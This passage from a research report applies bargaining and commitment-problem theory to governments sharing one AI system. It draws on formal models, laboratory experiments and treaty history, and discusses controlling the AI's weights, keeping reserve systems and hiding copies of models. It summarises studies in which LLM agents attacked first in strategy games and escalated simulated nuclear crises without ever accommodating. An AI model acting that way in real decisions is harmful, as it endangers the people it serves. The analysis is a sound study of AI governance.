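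The governments would still have to agree on the permanent rules, and might fight hard over them. Equal vetoes give them an obvious place to settle, and Fearon thinks such focal points can decide this kind of dispute. But partners of very different strength may not accept equality, as Forethought's plan to give the United States 52% of the votes suggests. Whatever the rules are, the AI would have to accept new weights at every renewal while refusing any that only one government had approved. Its developers would have to train it to tell authorised changes from unauthorised ones, even when one of the governments was trying to deceive it.

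## Factions, third parties and the cost of keeping a rival system

An AI that accepts only changes approved by both governments still has to know who speaks for each government. So far, this report has treated A and B as single actors who care about their country's total share. In practice, a party, a ministry or a few executives decide, and they may care most about staying in charge.

### When leaders keep their jobs by breaking off

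Powell shows with a small model that this can prevent a deal even when both countries would be better off with any of many possible divisions than with a breakdown. Country A has two factions. The ruling faction decides whether to accept A's share x or break off, and then divides whatever A gets. To deter the other faction from launching a coup or civil war, it must give that faction at least a fraction λ, which is no more than half. A faction therefore gets 1 − λ of A's share when in office and λ when out of office.

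The ruling faction keeps office with probability r if it accepts the deal, and with probability r′ if it breaks off and A prevails. If A loses, both factions get nothing. As before, p is A's chance of prevailing and d is the fraction of all value that a breakdown destroys. The ruling faction can expect

- x[r(1 − λ) + (1 − r)λ] from accepting, and
- p(1 − d)[r′(1 − λ) + (1 − r′)λ] from breaking off.

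B, still a single actor, will concede at most p(1 − d) + d. No deal is possible if even that share is worth less to A's leaders than breaking off, which simplifies to

p(1 − d)(r′ − r)(1 − 2λ) > d[r(1 − λ) + (1 − r)λ]

The left side is what the leaders gain from a firmer hold on office, and the right side is the share they expect to get of the value a deal would save.

Suppose p = 0.6 and d = 0.2. A as a whole would accept any share above 0.48, and B would concede up to 0.68. Suppose also that λ = 0.2 and that A's leaders have a 0.5 chance of staying in office if they sign, but a 0.9 chance if they break off and win. The left side is then 0.115 and the right side is 0.1, so the talks fail. At B's maximum offer, the leaders expect 0.34 from signing and 0.355 from breaking off. The opposition expects 0.34 from the deal and only 0.125 from a breakdown. It would compensate the leaders for the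 0.015 difference, but it can't commit to doing so once it holds office.

The condition can hold only if a breakdown improves the leaders' chances of keeping office. Powell adds that it is more likely to hold when A is more likely to win, when fighting destroys less and when office is worth more. The stronger partner's internal politics may therefore be the greater danger.

A shared AI could make these numbers worse, although Powell's model takes r and r′ as given. If A's leaders rely on a national AI system for popularity or surveillance, giving B a veto over it might lower r, and seizing sole control might raise r′. The head of a company might have to answer to a new board after joining a shared project, but could keep the model and the job by leaving the project. λ is small if whoever holds office also decides what A's share of the AI works on.

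In this example, B could make a deal possible by raising the leaders' chance of staying in office from 0.50 to 0.54, perhaps by letting them announce the deal before an election or keep their own appointees in the project. But B would then be taking sides in A's politics, and the opposition might repudiate the agreement when it took over. A deal would also become possible if λ were at least 0.24. A clause in the agreement reserving part of A's weight for the opposition's voters wouldn't achieve this, because it would lapse in a breakdown, and the leaders care about what they could keep afterwards. A constitutional limit inside A might survive a breakdown.

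If a breakdown endangers the leaders' jobs instead, they may settle for too little. With r = 0.9 and r′ = 0.5, they would accept any share above about 0.32, although A as a whole could expect 0.48 from breaking off. B would find it easy to reach a deal with these leaders, but their successors might not accept such a low share.

Powell compares his result with work by the economists Besley and Coate on elected leaders who pass up worthwhile public investments that would hurt their chances of staying in power. Leaders can also act wastefully to constrain their successors, as when a party runs up debt to make its opponents less willing to spend. A government that expected to lose the next election might similarly commit A's computing time on the shared AI for years ahead.

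Chadefaux describes how domestic politics can also block the trade of leverage for benefits when people value a source of power for its own sake. In 1930 the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, signed a naval treaty that many right-wing politicians and the army saw as treason, and someone tried to assassinate him that year. Giving up a national AI could provoke a similar reaction.

A new leader may also cancel concessions that the old one had scheduled. Patell and Guest's type shift problem concerns leaders who might turn on a rival, but Chadefaux's point also covers a successor from the armed forces who simply likes having weapons. If A had promised to surrender control rights in steps over five years, B would have to discount the later steps, so A might need to hand over more at the start.

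### When reassuring one partner alarms another

So far, A has had to satisfy only B. Chadefaux shows that a third party can cause a trade of leverage for benefits to fail, because whatever A gives up to reassure B also weakens A against everyone else.

In his model (with the letters changed to match the running example), A bargains with B and separately with a third party, C, in each of two periods. The stakes, like territory, provide both benefits and strength. A is growing stronger relative to B and must make a concession to keep B from breaking off. That concession leaves A weaker when it next bargains with C. If A breaks off with B instead, it is much stronger against C after a victory and much weaker after a defeat.

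Let q be C's chance of prevailing against A. A prefers to break off with B if

q(after a deal) > p × q(after a victory) + (1 − p) × q(after a defeat) + (c_A + c_B)/δ

where p is A's chance against B, and c_A and c_B are the costs of that fight. Suppose p = 0.6, each side's cost is 0.1 and δ = 0.9. Suppose C's chance against A would be 0.1 if A had beaten B and 0.7 if A had lost. The right side is then about 0.56. If satisfying B would weaken A so much that C's chance rose to 0.6, A would rather fight B, even though the two could have settled if C didn't exist.

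The problem grows if A also bargains with D and E, because one concession to B weakens A's position with each of them. Chadefaux sees no clear way to prevent war in such cases by bargaining over power. But he calls his assumptions unrealistic, since he rules out alliances and assumes that B and C don't deal with each other. The principals of one AI would all deal with each other, so C would also have to worry about what B gained.

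Suppose that three governments share an AI and that changing its goals takes two-thirds of the votes. A holds 40%, B 32% and C 28%, so A can change the goals with the support of either partner. B fears that the other two will outvote it, so A gives it two percentage points as a reason to stay. A and C now hold only 66%, which gives B a veto. But A and B together still hold 72% and no longer need C. C now has a reason to leave because its votes, though unchanged in number, can no longer pass or block anything.

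The 1772 partition of Poland was a harsher version. According to Chadefaux, Russia's victories over Turkey had alarmed Austria, and the partition restored the balance of power by compensating Austria with Polish territory.

A party can avoid the problem by making concessions that affect only one relationship. On 30 July 1914, the French prime minister, René Viviani, ordered French troops to withdraw ten kilometres from the whole German border. This made a French attack on Germany harder without shrinking the army, though General Joffre later reversed the order. Similarly, A could give B a switch that cuts off only A's access to the shared AI. C's service would continue, and A would keep its votes and chips for its dealings with C.

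### When guarding the agreement costs more than ending it

A principal that can't rely on its partners may keep its own AI in reserve, in case one of them seizes the shared system or turns it against the others. Microsoft began building its own AI models while it still licensed OpenAI's. But a reserve uses chips and staff that could have done other work, and the bargaining models so far have assumed that keeping the peace takes no resources.

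Powell drops that assumption in a model of the choice between *guns and butter*, meaning between military spending and consumption. Suppose A and B spend fractions m_A and m_B of the total value on their reserves in every period. A side that wins a breakdown no longer has a rival to guard against and can stop spending. If both are very patient, at least one of them prefers a breakdown when

d < m_A + m_B + (1 − d)Δp

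Here Δp is the difference between A's chance of winning when A has armed for an attack and its chance when B has.

A breakdown can be worth more than an agreement even if Δp is zero, whereas Powell's general condition requires a shift in leverage. Suppose each side's reserve uses up 0.06 per period and a breakdown would destroy a tenth of the value. An agreement leaves 0.88 per period for the two sides to divide, while the winner of a breakdown would have 0.90. If A has a 0.6 chance of winning, A can expect 0.54 from a breakdown and B can expect 0.36. No division of 0.88 gives both sides that much.

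President Eisenhower seems to have considered this logic in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Powell quotes a letter in which Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterrence, if it continued indefinitely, would drive the United States into war or dictatorship, and wondered whether duty to future generations might then require starting a war at the best available moment. He apparently believed that deterrence would work, and his concern was the expense.

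Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, argues that peace sometimes leaves both sides worse off than war. He attributes the Iraq War to the costs of arming, the civil conflicts in Iraq after the earlier Gulf War to the costs of sanctions, and the American War of Independence to the costs of extracting tribute. On this reasoning, the safeguards for a shared AI are also costs of peace, because audits, idle deposits, and delays while both governments approve a change use up some of the value the agreement was supposed to save.

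When the parties are more patient, smaller running costs can be enough to make a breakdown worthwhile. Suppose a breakdown causes one-time damage worth 2, and the AI produces benefits worth 1 per period. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a breakdown becomes worthwhile once the reserves and safeguards cost about 0.22 per period. With δ = 0.99, the threshold falls to about 0.02.

The guns-versus-butter argument assumes that a breakdown ends the rivalry. If the loser could build another AI within two years, the winner would have to keep spending on protection and would save much less. The argument is therefore strongest if one side could win control for good.

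### Why wanting peace can make it harder to keep

A reserve might be worth its cost if it made a partner's threats believable. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) examines why such threats often fail. It starts from a gap in the theory of commitment problems, which doesn't make clear how two sides could ever settle a war that such a problem caused. Yet 67 of the 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended without total military victory.

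In their model, two sides with limited resources dispute a prize. In each period they can agree to redistribute everything, and then each decides whether to attack without knowing what the other will do. A battle uses up resources on both sides and may cause one to collapse, in which case the other takes everything that remains. If only one side attacks, the other bears the whole risk of collapse.

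Peace lasts only if a surprise attack would lead to enough further fighting that it isn't worth the risk. But once an attack has failed to win outright, both sides would want to settle as soon as they can. Each side knows this, so neither can credibly threaten a long war, and a surprise attack seems to carry little risk.

In one worked example, each side starts with 30 units, the prize is worth 12, and each battle uses up 1 unit from each side. Each battle has a 0.18 chance of making one side collapse. If the two could credibly threaten to fight until one was exhausted, they could make peace in the sixth period. Because they can't, they fight twelve battles and settle in the thirteenth period if both are still standing, which has about a 9% chance of happening. By then, 48 of the original 72 units (including the prize) remain. An equal split gives each side 24, less than the 30 it would have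 kept by conceding the prize at the start.

They can settle at that point partly because less is left to seize, and partly because they would otherwise have to fight seven more battles before peace became possible again.

For A and B, the equivalent of a battle might be a month in which each locks the other out and the AI does no useful work. If everyone expects the partners to reconcile within a week, A risks little by attempting a seizure. A reserve could help B deter A by letting B manage without the shared system for a year.

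In an earlier draft, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) treat costly deterrence and the commitment problem as separate causes of war, whereas Powell calls costly deterrence a different type of commitment problem. Either way, the two make each other worse. Leventoğlu and Slantchev note in the published article that adding a choice between guns and butter to their model would make peace even harder. Each side would want to save on arms, which would give it a reason to fight shorter wars and would weaken the threats that keep the peace. If B lets its reserve run down to save money, A may conclude that B couldn't hold out for long.

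### When a reserve steadies the bargain

Whether reserves help depends mainly on how much they reduce the advantage of surprise and how much they cost. In the earlier surprise-seizure example, no division worked because A's chance of winning was 0.75 if it moved first and only 0.45 if B did.

Now suppose that each side has a reserve that keeps running after a seizure, which changes A's chances to 0.66 and 0.54. With a breakdown still costing each side 0.1, A needs only 0.56 and B only 0.36, a total of 0.92. If each reserve costs 0.025 per period, 0.95 remains to be divided and a deal is possible. If each costs 0.05, only 0.90 remains and the deal fails again. (These figures combine Fearon's example with Powell's point about running costs, and assume that the winner of a breakdown can stop paying for its reserve.)

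A reserve that is too good causes the same problem as giving every partner a copy of the model. If the cheaper reserves halved each side's loss from a breakdown to 0.05, A and B would need 1.02 between them, and no deal would be possible. The most useful reserve would probably keep hospitals, power grids and defences running for some months but remain a poor substitute for the shared AI. It would also cost much less than staying at the frontier.

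Reserves should also be roughly equal. Leventoğlu and Slantchev measure each side's *resolve* by the number of battles it could survive, and find peace easiest when both sides have equal resolve. If B would run out of resources after a few weeks, the threat of a long contest means little, however large A's reserve is. But giving both sides more resources doesn't help. If each side in their example started with 35 units instead of 30, they would fight five more battles before settling, because the winner takes over what the loser has left. A would also gain more from a seizure if it could capture and use B's reserve, so B should store its reserve where A can't reach it, or be able to erase it.

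Slantchev (2004) observes that military mobilisation costs money whether or not war follows, and that it raises the chance of winning. A reserve similarly costs money whether or not it is used, and it gives its builder more leverage. If one principal starts building a reserve during the partnership, the other may therefore break off before it is ready. The principals could avoid this by finishing their reserves before they sign, or by building them at the same pace and inspecting each other's work.

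Secrecy would make matters worse. In a model of nuclear programmes that Coe developed with Muhammet Bas, one state sees only part of another's progress, which can lead to recurring crises and mistaken preventive wars. A state in the model may also refuse a deal to stop now because it expects a better one once its programme has advanced. Some principals might likewise start their own AI mainly to get a larger share from their partners in return for giving it up.

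## What experiments and past treaties show

Nearly everything so far assumes that A and B calculate perfectly. Researchers have tested parts of the theory by paying students to bargain while one side's odds improve, and a few have recently put AI models in similar positions. Past treaties are also evidence, because states have sometimes divided things that later made one of them stronger.

### Does a longer future make bargaining fail?

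In Fearon's model, B in the data centre example would stay if it cared less about the future. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley tested this with 72 students.

Player A proposed how to divide one point, worth a dollar, and player B could accept or reject. Rejecting cost each player 0.2, and a lottery then gave one of them the whole point in that period and every later one. A's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 afterwards, and both players knew this. After each period a computer decided at random whether the game continued. The chance of continuing, which served as the discount factor, was 0.7 for half of the students and 0.3 for the other half.

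In Fearon's model, B should reject any first offer, even an offer of the full point, when the game is likely to continue, and should accept any offer of at least 0.73 when it is likely to end.

Students went through the whole set of opponents twice. The first time, B players rejected first offers equally often in the long and short games. The second time, they rejected 63% in the long game and 51% in the short one, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The difference was much clearer for generous offers of 0.7 or more, of which B players rejected 61% in the long game and 35% in the short one.

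The effect ran in the predicted direction and grew with experience, but it was far smaller than the model's all-or-nothing prediction. Many of the rejections in the short game came from A's mistakes. A peaceful deal was possible, but A needed to offer 0.73, and the students playing A offered only 0.56 on average at first and 0.63 later, so B was often right to refuse.

### Commitment, talk and the cost of fighting

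In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) ran a larger experiment with 470 students in Nanjing. In each of 20 rounds, a rising player and a declining player divided ten tokens and then another ten. The rising player made both offers. The declining player could fight for all twenty tokens at either stage, but fighting cost each side five tokens. The declining player's chance of winning fell from 0.8 in the first stage to 0.3 in the second.

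Fighting immediately was therefore worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player could hand over at most 10 tokens in the first stage and could not make a believable promise about the second. Each of the other treatments changed one feature of this game.

| Treatment | Students | Model predicts | Fought in first stage | Fought when offered all ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
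| Original game | 80 | Fight | 57% | 47% |
| Smaller shift (0.7 to 0.3) | 80 | Peace | 41% | 25% |
| Second offer is binding | 70 | Peace | 44% | – |
| Free conversation before each round | 80 | Fight | 29% | 23% |
| Same partner in all rounds | 80 | Fight | 37% | 33% |
| Fighting costs 9 each | 40 | Peace | 27% | 8% |
| Fighting costs 1 each | 40 | Fight | 72% | 65% |

The rising players understood their problem. In the original game, they offered an average of 8.3 of the first ten tokens. Once they were strong, they offered an average of about half a token of the second ten.

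Binding offers helped less than the theory implies. The rising player needed to promise at least 11 tokens over the two stages, but promised less in 42% of cases. Even when it promised enough, the declining player fought about a third of the time. Binding offers raised declining players' earnings from 10.2 to 11.8 tokens but left rising players' earnings about the same, at 3.6 tokens compared with 3.7 without them. If A paid to build an AI that could enforce A's promises to B, most of the benefit might go to B, and the two would still have to agree on terms.

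Non-binding conversation cut fighting by half. Pairs tended to settle on one of two equal splits, in which the declining player got either all ten tokens in the first stage and none in the second, or five in each. The second split requires the declining player to trust a partner who will soon be much stronger. Declining players rejected a first offer of five 66% of the time without conversation and 31% of the time with it. Announcing a plan for the second stage through the computer had no measurable effect in any treatment, so conversation seems to have helped in some way that stating a plan didn't.

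Abbink and colleagues suggest two reasons why so many declining players accepted a deal that, according to the model, they should refuse. Players may prefer ten certain tokens to a gamble worth 11, and they may see ten out of twenty as fair. When fighting cost only 1 and was worth 15, most players fought despite the fair-looking offer.

Concerns about fairness could also make peace harder to reach. When fighting cost 9, an offer of seven tokens should have been enough to prevent a fight, but declining players kept insisting on ten. Rising players learned to give them ten, and by the later rounds almost nobody fought.

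In both experiments the shift in power came from outside the bargain, like A's new data centre. Abbink and colleagues leave for later work the case in which a player's gain today raises its chance of winning tomorrow, but they expect it to produce more fighting than a shift from outside. Fearon's 1996 result, in which small enough concessions never lead to war, suggests the opposite. Nobody seems to have tested this case in the laboratory, although it is the mechanism that matters most for a shared AI.

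### An equal split while strength changes

Some designs for a shared AI would permanently fix equal shares. Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025), in *War and Peace*, studied a similar arrangement with 296 students at Shandong University. Two players shared a pie equally in each of 21 periods unless one of them challenged. A challenge destroyed a tenth of that period's pie, cost the challenger another hundredth of it, and divided the remainder according to strength. One player's strength rose from 0.2 to 0.8 in steps of 0.03, while the other's fell by the same amount.

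A player who cares only about money should challenge whenever its strength is above about 0.57, whether or not the pie is growing. That produces conflict in 16 of the 21 periods, or 76%. But the students fought in 74% of periods when the pie shrank over time, 68% when it stayed constant and 58% when it grew. Early restraint also seemed to last. Pairs that fought in the first period fought in 78% of the later ones, against 38% for pairs that started peacefully.

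Jiang and colleagues explain the difference partly by reciprocity. The player who is strong at the start holds back, hoping its partner will do the same later, when there is more to share.

That result offers only limited reassurance about an AI whose value is rising, because a challenge in this game settles only one period's division, and the main danger is a breakdown that settles everything. If a breakdown did settle everything, as in Fearon's model, a growing pie would give the declining side more reason to fight early, because more of the total value would arrive after that side had become weak.

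*Pre-Analysis Plan* (Dong and Huang, 2026) describes a newer experiment that would let the declining player respond without fighting, by giving up two points for a sanction that improves its later odds. Closer economic integration increases the number of points to divide but also speeds up the shift in power. At the middle level of integration, fighting is worth 15 points to the declining player and the first pot holds only 13, so the model predicts conflict. At the deepest level, fighting is still worth 15 points, but the first pot holds 20.

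According to the plan, sanctions keep the peace at the deepest level of integration, but its own figures imply peace there even without them. The sanction does change the division, giving the declining player 18 points instead of 15. For a shared AI, the sanction corresponds to the limited response that B lacks in Fearon's game. In March 2026 the registry entry, *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War* (2026), listed the study as still in development, so there are predictions but no results.

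### When the players are AI models

The principals might let AI systems negotiate for them. No published study appears to have tested AI agents bargaining while bargaining power shifts, but two studies from 2026 come close.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play 320 games. In each period an agent could attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. An agent did best by attacking a passive opponent and worst by doing nothing while the other attacked. With two agents and an unknown number of periods, 65% of games ended in an attack, nearly always in the first period. Adding a third agent raised the figure to 81%. Public messages lowered it to 43%. When the agents knew there would be exactly ten periods, every game ended in an attack.

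Standard theory predicts the last result, because restraint has no value in the final period, therefore none in the period before it, and so on back to the first. The result is still a reason for caution about fixed-term agreements, since an AI negotiator that knows the expiry date may treat it as a reason to move early.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put three AI models in charge of rival nuclear powers for 21 simulated crises. The models could choose anything from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, and when pressed, the models at most reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but three-quarters of those with a deadline.

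Neither study is much evidence of how a government would behave, as Chupilkin explicitly acknowledges. The results may not even be stable for the language models tested. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), earlier researchers found that rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. Still, every peaceful path in Fearon's model requires one side to accept a worse position quietly, which the language models in Payne's study never did.

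### Concessions that moved the military balance

At Munich in September 1938, Britain, France and Italy agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border districts of Czechoslovakia, which contained most of the country's fortifications. German troops moved in zone by zone, but the whole transfer took about ten days. Hitler had called it his last territorial demand in Europe. In March 1939 his army occupied Prague and the rest of the Czech lands without a battle.

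This looks like a jump in leverage followed by exactly the demand that the models predict. But in the models, the side that would lose the leverage refuses to concede. Czechoslovakia had no seat at the conference, and the governments that made the concession gave up no land of their own. Two of three principals sharing an AI could likewise trade away a control right that mainly protected the third.

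Historians still argue over whether Britain at Munich was sensibly buying time to rearm or needlessly giving up a well-armed ally. The answer depends on how much its leaders cared about later risks compared with immediate ones. Tingley quotes the political scientists Ripsman and Levy, who think such time horizons are extremely hard to measure and usually short in democracies, which weakens the case for acting early. Munich is also an imperfect test because Britain was still unsure what Hitler wanted.

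The outcome was the opposite in the Golan Heights, where Israel wouldn't give up a strategic position. Israel captured the plateau from Syria in 1967, and Syria failed to retake it in 1973. The two countries did agree to a smaller division in 1974, under which Israel withdrew from a narrow strip, United Nations observers took over a buffer zone, and both sides limited the troops and heavy weapons they kept nearby. Israel kept most of the plateau and extended its own law there in 1981. Talks about returning it continued until 2000 and failed. Accounts differ on how much military concerns, access to the Sea of Galilee, and domestic politics each contributed to the failure.

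The 1974 agreement between Israel and Syria kept their front mostly quiet for fifty years. When the Syrian government fell in December 2024, Israel sent troops into the buffer zone, and its prime minister said the agreement had collapsed. The limits on forces had worked while each government could punish the other's violations, but they stopped working when one of those governments lost power.

### Bargaining over power itself

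Chadefaux cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example of a rising state trading away future strength. After the First World War, Britain had the largest navy, but the United States had announced it would build one "second to none". An adviser warned President Wilson in 1919 that relations with Britain were starting to resemble those between Britain and Germany before the war.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 divided battleship tonnage among the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. Tonnage can be divided in almost any proportion, limited only by the size of individual ships. The United States gave up 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The deal was largely a trade of one kind of leverage for another, since Japan accepted the lower ratio in return for an American and British promise not to strengthen most of their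 bases in the western Pacific.

The rivalry then moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. Another treaty in 1930 closed that gap. But many in Japan resented their country's lower ratio, and in December 1934 its government gave notice that it would leave. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The agreement had covered ships but not the shipyards, the industry behind them or the politics of the governments that signed it.

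The treaty's effect is open to argument. Chadefaux thinks it eased a dangerous rivalry that people now underrate because no war followed. Another possible reading is that Britain and the United States were unlikely to fight, and that all the signatories wanted to save money. Chadefaux notes that Britain and Germany showed some naval restraint from 1912 to 1914 to stop the spending, and that Germany's motive, at least, was not to avoid war.

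The European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four neighbours founded by treaty in 1951, regulated the sources of power instead of weapons. Its members placed their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority, which could monitor producers and fine them. As Chadefaux points out, the Authority couldn't physically enforce anything, but it could give early warning, and the rules were precise enough that a sustained violation would look deliberate. Germany could also keep growing, which the 1919 Treaty of Versailles had made difficult.

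This agreement ran its full fifty years, until 2002, by which time the European Union had taken over its work. That makes it the most successful of the four, but also the hardest to interpret. Chadefaux accepts that the Community was partly a trading arrangement. The economic historian Alan Milward put more weight on France's need for German coal. In 1951 West Germany had no army and had foreign troops on its soil, so the members weren't relying on the High Authority alone to keep the peace.

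### Counting wars, and the build-ups nobody sees

A few cases can't show how often shifts in power lead to war. In the best-known count, as Abbink and colleagues report, Graham Allison examined 16 occasions on which a rising power challenged a ruling one and found that 12 ended in war. But Allison selected the cases, and his count can't separate wars caused by commitment problems from those caused by bluffing or ambition. The historian A. J. P. Taylor went further and claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

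Systematic tests are harder to find. In 2011, Tingley found little systematic work on how time horizons and preventive war interact. Powell supported his argument with cases rather than statistics.

The wars historians can count may also be a misleading sample. Chadefaux suggests that states often hold back from growth or conquest that would alarm others, so many dangerous shifts in power never happen and leave no treaty. This is plausible, but it makes his theory hard to refute, since the theory can explain both the presence and the absence of negotiations.

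In 2014, the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro made a related argument in which a state chooses whether to shift the balance of power by arming. If a rival can see a large build-up coming and attack first, the state has no reason to start one. War becomes likely mainly when the build-up can be hidden, because the state may then arm and the rival may attack on suspicion. Their leading example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

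The data centre example shows how much depends on detection. Suppose A's chance of prevailing will stay at 0.6 unless A builds a private copy of the AI, which would raise it to 0.8 from the next period. If A doesn't build, it can take 0.7 of the benefits for ever, which is worth 7. If it builds and B notices in time, B breaks off and A gets 5. If B doesn't notice, A gets about 8.8. A therefore gains by building whenever B's chance of noticing is below about 47%. (The figures use Fearon's 1995 model, ignore the cost of building and assume that B doesn't act on mere suspicion.)

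But B's suspicion alone could end the project. Because A makes the offers, B gets no more from staying than from breaking off, so any suspicion of a hidden copy would make it prefer to leave. If A weren't building anything, it would want B's inspectors to look everywhere.

### What carries over to a shared AI

The treaties dealt with things that were slow to build and hard to hide. A battleship takes years to build, and observers can count tanks near a buffer zone. Data centres and large stocks of chips are similar enough that limits like those in the Washington treaty might work for them. But someone could copy a trained model in hours and keep the copy on a few machines. Copying therefore probably belongs among Debs and Monteiro's hidden cases, unless the keys or the hardware prevent it.

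The Coal and Steel Community is the closest precedent for the rest of the project, since it gave every member a continuous view of an industry with both civilian and military uses. A joint staff with access to records of computing time could do the same for AI. But a lead in steel does little to speed up the next year's steelmaking, whereas a lead in AI may help to build the next system, so warnings about AI would have to come sooner to be useful.

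The laboratory results carry over less directly. The students knew the exact odds and were playing for a few dollars, while A and B would have to guess what each control right was worth. The most useful hint may be that declining players often accepted a slightly bad deal when fighting was costly, but mostly refused one when fighting cost little compared with the prize. Two governments that regarded the AI as decisive would be closer to the second case. Conversation halved the fighting when fighting cost each side five tokens, but nobody tested it in the treatment where fighting cost one.
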